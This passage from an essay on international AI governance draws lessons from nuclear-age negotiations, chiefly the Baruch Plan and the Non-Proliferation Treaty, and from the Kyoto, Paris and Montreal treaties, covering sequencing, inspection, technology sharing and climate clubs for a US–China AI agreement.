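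The error about timing affected the bargaining. A leader that expects to stay ahead for a decade sees less reason to make concessions to win its rival's consent than one that expects to stay ahead for three years. Zaidi and Dafoe list confidence in a long lead as one reason many American officials only weakly supported international control.

### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about how serious the offer was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study issued as the United States prepared for its second round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, described the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at control. There is good evidence for that view. Influential American officials considered giving up the country's atomic monopoly, and the plan's last stage would have required the United States to give up both its bombs and its exclusive know-how. On this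 reading, the plan failed because of mistrust. In February and March 1946 alone, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

Other historians think that Baruch designed the plan to be refused. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, considers it an "obvious propaganda ploy". Gregg Herken's history supports a milder version, in which Baruch and his team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They think much the same of the Soviet side, which in their view wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its programme.

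The two readings may describe different people at different times. The consultants planned a balance of plants across countries, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted only a refusal. Baruch, who pressed for a vote over Soviet objections, is harder to defend. Zaidi and Dafoe think he changed the report partly out of vanity, and perhaps also to protect private companies' role in the nuclear industry.

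This weakens the plan as a counterexample to the common claim. A leader risks little by offering to limit itself if it expects its rival to refuse, or if it can back out before it has to accept limits itself. The March report is better evidence that people inside a leading state can want real limits on that state, but it came from advisers, and the government changed their plan before offering it.

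### Would Stalin have accepted any terms?

Stalin was probably never going to accept the Baruch Plan. The best evidence is that he had committed to building a Soviet bomb ten months before Baruch presented it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he does not seem to have greatly feared the bomb or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise argues that he would not have accepted a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have locked in the American position.

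In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's papers in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in late 1946. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had suggested it because the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting any mention of control. Holloway warns against inferring that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

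Gromyko was speaking many years later, and historians have much less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones. His second remark also leaves a little room for doubt. If Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to cheat or stall, a sequence of steps he could trust might have made a difference.

Whether better sequencing can win over a follower depends on how the follower sees the race, as the constructed bargaining example from the discussion of race models illustrates. In that example, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0.3 and an equal split 0.65. Suppose a process abandoned halfway leaves the follower in second place, with 0.3. A follower that sees a 20% risk of catastrophe in a race, and gives itself a 20% chance of winning, should sign if it thinks the leader is more than about 15% likely to complete the last stage. A follower that sees no danger and gives itself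 an even chance of winning values the race at 0.65, the same as an equal split, so it gains nothing by signing even if it is certain that the leader will keep its word. Stalin seems to have been much closer to the second follower. Better sequencing could have persuaded the first, but it could have done little to change Stalin's confidence or his lack of fear.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and that better policymaking would not have saved it. Success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity between the two countries.

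### What carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes from Baruch's failure that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. That lesson applies fairly directly to AI. If China had to open its data centres to inspectors before the United States slowed its AI development, it would have the same complaint that Wallace made on the Soviet Union's behalf. The United States would share Baruch's objection if it had to stop training its best models before inspections began.

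The conflict between openness and security also applies to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Inspectors who learn enough about a data centre to rule out secret training may also learn where it is vulnerable and how its owner builds models.

AI is a very different technology from atomic energy. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies do most AI development and may resist a treaty that their own government wants. Uranium had few other important uses in 1946, so an international authority could have taken control of all of it without disrupting much of the world's economy. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which are also scarce and come from few suppliers, but the same chips can train a dangerous model and run a bank's customer service.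 Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless atomic work was "not hard and fast", and it would be much harder to draw for AI.

The timescales are also shorter for AI. Baruch worried about a response window of 12 months. The gap between American and Chinese models is shorter than that, and Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for leaving an AI agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe point to two further differences that make AI harder to control. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the worst AI accidents people fear have not happened. And once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little, so rivals have a natural place to stop, but nobody has identified such a point for AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* adds that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development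 of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

An AI agreement should be easier in one respect, because the United States and China could take the same first step. Both train advanced models in large data centres, and each could open a data centre to inspectors or limit one training run on the same day. The United States and the Soviet Union had no equal first step to take in 1946, because only the United States had bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe name parity as a condition that might have helped those two sides find a symmetrical bargain, and Boudreaux and colleagues think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

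## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: unequal duties in return for technology

By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. The result was the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It is probably the closest thing to a freeze that most of the world has accepted. It let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, with no deadline for giving them up, which avoided the dispute over sequence that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

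### What each side promised

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other country joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however close it is to building a bomb.

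| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help others get them | Must not make, receive or seek help in making them |
| III | May export nuclear material only if it will be under inspection | Same export rule, plus inspection of all their own peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | Must help to spread peaceful nuclear technology | Same duty, and a right to take part in the exchange |
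| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Same duty |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | May leave on three months' notice |

The duties in the right-hand column are much easier to check. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can count a country's uranium, but nobody can measure whether a state is negotiating in good faith, as Article VI requires, and that article sets no deadline. Article IV calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge without naming a quantity, a price or a supplier. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block any amendment, so the other members can't tighten these promises without the consent of all five.

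The non-nuclear states' one source of leverage was the treaty's renewal. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament.

### Two leaders making rules for the rest

In the 1950s, both superpowers shared nuclear technology with allies, including France and China, as the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) recounts. Well into the 1960s, each still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons.

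Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that both superpowers came to see nuclear-armed allies as a problem because France and China became much harder to manage once they had the bomb. In their game-theoretic model of what happened next, most countries would give up the bomb if they expected their neighbours to do the same. A few want it regardless, and if they succeed, their neighbours lose their reason to hold back, so somebody has to coerce those few. The superpowers could manage this only because most countries complied voluntarily, and each would do it only if the other did not exploit the situation.

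Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at other countries' expense. One early step was to settle the question of NATO nuclear sharing. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO force, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the two governments resolved the issue between 1964 and 1966, which opened the way to the treaty.

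The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), Nuti gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which made both sides want to stabilise Europe, and to Soviet fear of West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device, Moscow did not criticise it.

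This evidence favours Nuti on Soviet motives, though it doesn't rule out the other explanation for the American side. On either account, the leading states resisted limits on themselves and worked hard for limits on others, which fits a narrow version of the common claim. They kept building weapons for years after signing and still had thousands when the Cold War ended.

### How countries without the bomb answered

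The American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear countries, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Washington and Moscow revised the text from the second half of 1967, and those negotiations produced the guarantees on peaceful technology and the commitment to disarmament talks. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

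The followers asked for something in return for accepting a freeze, and most of them then signed. *The Nuclear Club* recounts that in May 1968 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asked an audience of American officers how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" built the bomb. Germany, Japan and Italy joined the treaty, but India did not.

India objected that the treaty discriminated. It would have required India to give up the bomb permanently while China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, kept its own. India also had less protection than the other three countries on Rostow's list, which were all American allies. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful.

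France and China also stayed out until 1992, partly because they resented rules that the superpowers had drafted. A model of leaders and followers tends to leave out this motive. Concern for rank can't easily explain their refusal, because both had tested before the 1967 cut-off. The treaty would have recognised them as nuclear-weapon states, and they would have given up very little by signing.

India had made the plutonium for its test in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition among exporters was key to India's programme, since a supplier that asked too many questions could lose the sale. In 1975 seven exporting countries began meeting to agree on common rules, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They listed goods they would sell only under inspection, and promised restraint in selling plants for enriching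 uranium or extracting plutonium, which can produce bomb fuel. France took part though it had not yet joined the treaty.

Many developing countries saw these controls as a breach of Article IV. They had agreed not to seek nuclear weapons in return for the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and now a group of exporters was deciding how much exchange was possible. The exporters could reasonably reply that Article IV protects peaceful technology only if a country keeps its promise not to seek weapons. But their rules also restricted countries that had kept that promise. The complaint persists. Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, argues that non-nuclear countries pursuing peaceful technology have faced distrust for decades, despite their "inalienable right" to it.

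The exporters weakened their own case in 2008 when, at American urging, they exempted India from their group's main condition. India could then buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had refused the treaty and built the bomb. Nuti attributes the American policy to more urgent strategic priorities after the attacks of September 2001. A country behind in AI that is weighing a similar bargain today could reasonably conclude that the penalty for refusing is not always severe.

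The treaty has nonetheless lasted. doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* counts 190 members, excluding North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status is disputed. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are not members. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. About 40 countries have the ability to build them.

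The treaty has many members, but they often fail to agree. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as had the previous two. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection.

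In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) treats this as a regional dispute like those that deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences. That is a fair reading of the last day, but the conference president reported difficulties with more than one section. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions in late November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main promises.

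### Why sharing can hold where payment fails

*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, presents a model of AI competition inspired by the NPT. A leading state is some number of discoveries ahead of a follower. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery is worth more to a state if the other doesn't have it. Any new discovery might also be the decisive one, *transformative AI*, which benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period.

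The two states can race or make a deal. Under the deal, the follower stops its research, and the leader shares one of its older discoveries whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the follower restarts its research, the race resumes permanently.

The leader and the follower can both gain from this exchange. The follower gets a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested, and pays nothing for research. The leader is sure to reach the prize first. Both can also expect fewer accidents, because only one state is now trying out untested technology.

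In the main example in *The IAEA Solution*, research reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state once they share it, so the leader loses 0.45 in each later period for every discovery it hands over. Whether it is willing to accept that loss depends on how far ahead it is.

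| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Follower | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would stop | Deal |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Would stop | Race |

When the gap is 1, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. When it is 3, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when everyday advances in AI are fairly valuable and the final prize is very valuable. If everyday advances are worth little, a wide enough gap prevents a race because the follower gives up or accepts a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents one.

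Surprisingly, high stakes help sustain the deal. If the loser's penalty fell from 4 to 1, the follower would stop at any gap, but the leader would no longer share at any gap, because it would have less to fear from a race. In the bargaining example from the discussion of race models, making second place less painful made agreement easier, but that example assumed both sides would keep their word. Here nobody enforces the deal, so the leader keeps sharing only while the follower's threat to race worries it.

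The same reasoning explains why money can fail. If the leader pays the follower to stop and shares nothing, every discovery widens the gap. Suppose a follower five discoveries behind would abandon the race without being paid. The leader will then stop paying when the gap reaches five. At a gap of four, the follower can see that coming, so it does better to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the leader never makes even the first payment. A single large payment at the start is no better, since the follower can take the money and race.

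Sharing avoids this because the follower never falls further behind and can always go back to racing. Article X of the NPT gives members a similar way out. A country that thinks the bargain has failed can leave with three months' notice and keep everything it has learned.

Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the leader may then pay for long enough to satisfy the follower. For some values in the model, payment works when sharing doesn't. The case for sharing is strongest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far away. Ordinary discoveries in AI are coming quickly in 2026, but many people in the field would dispute that the decisive one is probably far away.

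Stafford and Trager also tested what happens when one state can hide its work. A deal can survive even if the leader can't see the follower's research, as long as the prize is distant or accidents are harmful enough. It can also survive if the follower can't see the leader's discoveries and expects a transfer on a fixed schedule. But they examined each kind of secrecy separately, and the United States and China would face both at once.

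A bigger difficulty is that nothing in Stafford and Trager's model protects the follower from the winner. The leader keeps the decisive discovery, the game ends, and the follower permanently bears the cost of losing. It accepts the deal only because it would probably have lost anyway. Countries that signed the NPT faced a similar danger, but many of them had a superpower that had promised to defend them.

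### Technology, alliances and pressure

If protection persuaded countries to sign, technology may have mattered less than the treaty's bargain suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that countries could do without nuclear weapons if they were certain their patron would protect them. The historian Dane Swango goes further and rejects the idea that the NPT traded technology for restraint. Swango argues that the United States did not commit in 1968 to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty.

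American pressure also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded to give up their nuclear programmes. In an ISSF discussion of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Andrew Coe and Julia Macdonald were convinced by its argument that American sanctions were effective, Macdonald particularly for the period from the mid-1970s onwards.

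But pressure and technology are hard to separate. One tool on Bell's list is American leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes, which the United States has only if it supplies something those countries want to keep. Research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, which Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of civilian technology brought some countries into the treaty. After India's test, most major suppliers began to help only countries that belonged to non-proliferation agreements. The export controls that developing countries resented may therefore have made the bargain work better, by making the technology harder to get without signing.

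The more worrying objection is that civilian nuclear help spread the ability to build bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann's 2009 study found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and other researchers have reported similar results. It also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely. Neither finding establishes cause, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and one that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing the treaty.

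Stafford and Trager's model strengthens the objection. In their deal, the technology the leader shares brings the follower closer to the decisive discovery. This keeps the follower's threat to resume racing credible, so the spread of capability helps enforce the deal. If the leader shared only technology that was no help in a race, the follower's threat would weaken as the leader advanced, and the leader would have the same reason to stop sharing as it has to stop paying. The NPT seems to have survived this problem because most countries that could build a bomb had other reasons not to.

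Coe and Vaynman's account is the most plausible of these because it does not require one cause to explain every country. Countries with little interest in the bomb could accept the treaty's terms, and the superpowers could concentrate on the few that needed coercing. Data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that failed to join or comply support this account. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Enforcement was uneven, though. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and its defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that it would set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme "for the time being".

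American allies may soon provide a better test of how much American protection mattered. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a debate that resumed in 2026 over whether Washington might tolerate some allies getting the bomb. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official who had written about the idea, said, however, that the United States would "strenuously oppose" it. If allies that still have full access to civilian technology start weapons programmes because they no longer trust American protection, that would be strong evidence that access to technology was never enough to keep them from seeking the bomb.

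For AI, the precedent fits some countries much better than others. The United States could offer its allies protection and access to advanced models in return for staying away from the most dangerous work. It could also join China in setting rules for everyone else, as it once did with the Soviet Union. Neither deal would limit the United States or China. China doesn't rely on American protection, so an agreement between the two would have to rest on technology, pressure or fear of a shared disaster. American chip controls give Washington some of the leverage it once got from civilian reactors. But if the controls widen the American lead, Stafford and Trager's model implies that Washington will have less reason to offer China anything for its restraint.

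## Climate and ozone treaties: who should carry the cost of restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and put the heavier duties on everyone else. In climate negotiations, by contrast, poorer countries have asked the countries that industrialised first to cut their emissions first. Governments have argued about this since 1992 without settling it, but they agreed fairly quickly on how to share the cost of protecting the ozone layer.

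### Who should cut first

Under the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the 1992 treaty behind all later climate talks, countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. According to the preamble, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, this is because developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low. Treaties that follow this principle contain *differentiated obligations*, duties that vary with a state's wealth, capability or past responsibility.

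A late developer would object to a treaty that cut every country's emissions by the same percentage. Suppose a rich country emits 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a poor one emits 2. If both must cut by 10%, the rich country keeps 18 tonnes and the poor one keeps 1.8. Every rich country grew by burning fossil fuels, so a poor country held to 1.8 tonnes would have to stay poor or find another way to grow.

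Rich countries reply that exempting their rising competitors hurts their own economies and does little for the climate. If only some countries limit emissions, energy-intensive industries tend to move to the others, which economists call *leakage*. The first group loses the jobs, and the emissions continue elsewhere. Emissions were also growing fastest in developing countries, so a treaty that left them out could not stabilise the climate even if every rich country kept its promises.

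I think both arguments are sound. The developing countries' argument is mainly about fairness, and the rich countries' is mainly about whether the treaty would work.

### Kyoto and the Senate's two conditions

In 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate binding limits for industrialised countries and to exempt developing countries from any new commitments. American senators objected on 25 July 1997, before those talks had finished, by passing a resolution from Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows 95 votes in favour and none against.

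In the Byrd-Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*, 1997), the U.S. Senate said the United States should not sign an agreement limiting rich countries' emissions unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The Senate also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators warned of job losses and trade disadvantages but gave no estimate of either. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015.

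The resolution called for commitments "to limit or reduce" emissions, not for equal cuts. Such commitments could have included a ceiling on emissions growth, so a treaty with lighter duties for China and India might have satisfied the first condition. *Senate Report 105-54* lists a similar idea, "graduation requirements for developing countries," among the American negotiators' proposals, although these would not have required binding cuts.

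The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set no emissions limits for developing countries. Industrialised countries agreed to cut emissions by about 5% on average by 2008–12, and the American target was 7%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, the Clinton administration said it would not submit the protocol to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments. George W. Bush's administration then rejected it.

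In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to do three things at once: attract broad participation, make members comply and require large cuts. Kyoto's negotiators kept giving up one of these to get another. After the United States pulled out, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and insisted on more generous accounting for their forests before they would ratify. Russia and Ukraine joined with surplus allowances because their emissions had collapsed along with their economies. Japan could then count some of Ukraine's surplus towards its own target by buying it, which did not reduce emissions.

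Canada's Kyoto target was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but in 2005 its emissions were 25% above the 1990 level. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Barrett calls this punishment "self-inflicted" because a country had to consent to its own limit for that period, so it could escape the penalty by demanding a generous one.

The Senate's position only partly fits the common claim about leaders. The United States refused limits on itself, but the senators said this was because its rivals would have none, and they named terms they might accept.

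### From binding targets to self-set pledges

Several governments tried to break the deadlock with conditional offers. The European Union planned to cut its emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30% if the United States and other industrialised countries did the same. Japan's prime minister offered a 25% cut if all major economies agreed to ambitious targets. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett traces such offers back to Margaret Thatcher and finds that none had worked.

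One difficulty was deciding what counted as equal effort. A bill that passed the US House of Representatives in June 2009 would have cut American emissions by 20% from their 2005 level by 2020. Because emissions had risen by about 16% between 1990 and 2005, this was only about 7% below the 1990 level. The European Union preferred 1990 as the baseline, which suited it because heavy industry in its formerly communist members had shrunk since then. Negotiators limiting AI training would have a similar argument over which year's computing power to use.

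The House bill also required an annual report on whether China and India had adopted standards at least as strict as America's. It never became law, so President Obama went to the Copenhagen summit in December 2009 without legislation to support his offer. China and India would not accept binding international limits. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that the United States should reject any agreement that violated the 1997 resolution, as it had rejected Kyoto. The summit produced only a short political accord, under which countries listed pledges they had chosen themselves.

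The Paris Agreement of 2015 made that approach permanent. Every country has to submit a pledge and renew it every five years, but it chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. This made it much easier for rich and poor countries to join the same agreement, because no country had to accept a cut chosen by others. In Barrett's terms, negotiators gained participation by giving up most of their means of requiring large cuts. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that India announced plans to double its coal production not long before signing. Barrett said the rest of the world barely reacted.

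The United States left even this agreement twice. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2025), set the second exit for 27 January 2026. By then Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself, and a second notice, *United States of America* (2026), sets that exit for 27 February 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, and no other country has announced that it wants to leave.

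The United States sent no official delegation to the COP31 climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, its second absence in a row. But *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the venues were full of American governors, lawmakers and former officials. They were encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility".

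Rank does not easily explain these reversals. The United States had the world's largest economy when it joined, when it left and when it rejoined. It also had little to gain competitively by leaving a treaty that let it choose its own target. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* quotes a different reason from the White House, that many of the bodies the United States was leaving "promote radical climate policies". The party in power explains the timing much better than rank does. But both parties joined in the 95–0 vote, so opposition to a one-sided deal seems to have been broader than opposition to climate treaties in general.

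### How the Montreal Protocol won over China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. These chemicals destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Sunstein (2019) points out that ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases both stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and no country can solve either problem alone. These shared features therefore can't explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed.

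The treaty's terms explain part of this. Developing countries had to reach the same final limits as rich ones but had ten more years to do so. Since 1990, a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries has paid developing countries' compliance costs. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members also may not trade the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

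The trade ban becomes more powerful as the treaty grows. A country that stays out can sell its CFCs and refrigerators only to other outsiders, and each new member leaves it with fewer customers. The threat is also believable because carrying it out protects members' industries, which could otherwise be undercut if CFC production moved abroad. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban.

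China and India at first refused to join without money and technology, and India was planning to expand its production of CFCs. Governments agreed on the fund in 1990, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Inside Climate News attributes India's decision to its shrinking export market and the promise of payments, whose effects are hard to separate. The trade ban in the original treaty had not brought in either country by itself, which suggests that the fund was essential. But the ban was also becoming more costly for outsiders each year as more countries signed.

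Rich countries had a commercial reason to support the rules. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to develop replacements, so a ban that closed one market for them also opened another. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The process then encouraged further research, because a panel of industry experts reviewed substitutes and members tightened the limits as new substitutes appeared. In 1988 the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

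American senators accepted a long delay for developing countries in 1988 but rejected an exemption for them in 1997. Montreal committed all countries to the same end point, while Kyoto set no limits on developing countries' emissions. Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favorable" because the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, were large and the substitutes were fairly cheap. Replacing fossil fuels costs far more. The two treaties differed in both terms and costs, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of Montreal's success a better-designed climate treaty could have repeated.

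The arrangement also did not keep the followers out of the industry. Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, found that production of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes, began mostly in rich countries and later shifted. By 2015 China and India made half the world's output.

Enforcement has sometimes failed, as with the black market in CFCs in the 1990s and illegal production in China in the 2010s. Even so, the treaty has nearly eliminated CFCs. It has also helped the climate, because many ozone-depleting chemicals are greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the treaty had reduced greenhouse-gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

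### What it takes to make countries join

No world government exists to force states to keep a treaty, so an agreement has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties and concluded that they can often achieve little more than countries would alone.

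*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calculates why countries acting alone do too little to cut emissions. If each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and a country suffers 10% of it, that country will pay up to $2.50 to avoid emitting a tonne, although the world would gain from its paying up to $25. With ten equal countries, each would therefore make a tenth of the effort that would be best for all of them. Using the actual sizes of countries' economies, Nordhaus puts the figure at about 12%.

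A treaty can get countries to cut emissions more, but each new member makes leaving more tempting. When two countries cooperate, each considers the damage to both and spends up to $5 to cut a tonne of emissions. If all ten cooperate, each must spend up to $25 a tonne, and a country that leaves saves most of that cost while still benefiting from the other nine countries' cuts. In Nordhaus's version with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

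Nordhaus's solution is a *climate club*, whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the minimum price is $25 a tonne, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding what to do. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
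| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff on non-members, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club, but with a 4% tariff it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that change comes from the tariffs the United States would charge countries still outside, and this income would disappear if everyone joined. If every other region were in the club, a 2% tariff would still be enough to make joining worthwhile, because staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

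Nordhaus ran the same test on 15 regions covering the whole world. With no tariff, none of them joined. When the simulation began with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, the group always broke up. At a carbon price of $25, every region joined when the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff does not.

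In the model, the carbon price a region wanted from the club depended on its expected climate damage and its costs, and only loosely on its wealth. With damage of $25 a tonne, the best price was $14 for China, $28 for the United States, $31 for India and $38 for the European Union. India is much poorer than the United States but expects heavy damage from climate change, so it wanted slightly stricter rules.

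The model's main weakness is that it excludes retaliation. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid it, but governments would have to agree to that change too. Barrett thinks that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce a treaty many countries consider unfair could start a trade war. The size of the necessary tariff is also uncertain. Using a later model of the same kind, Bourany (2024) found that the best club would include every country except Russia, with a carbon price of $100 and a high tariff of 50% on outsiders.

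Nordhaus also leaves out payments between members, because they can make a coalition unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and some pair will always prefer another split. The Montreal fund seems to have avoided this problem by paying specifically for the cost of replacing the chemicals, so members were not dividing a general surplus. An AI agreement that compensated a follower for particular costs might be easier to hold together than one that promised it a fair share of the benefits.

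### Free-riding is a different problem from racing

A country that emits more carbon dioxide gets cheaper energy for a while, and the damage spreads across the world, but the country does not gain decisive power over its rivals. The main obstacle to a climate treaty is therefore free-riding. AI has that problem too, but countries are also racing to get ahead of one another in AI, and several remedies for free-riding work only when there is no such race.

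Climate change and the AI race differ in how a state should respond to its rival. In Nordhaus's model, a country's best level of emissions does not depend on what the others emit, because each extra tonne does the same damage. If China builds a coal plant, the United States has no new reason to build one. In the race models, a rival that speeds up or cuts its safety work often gives a state a reason to do the same.

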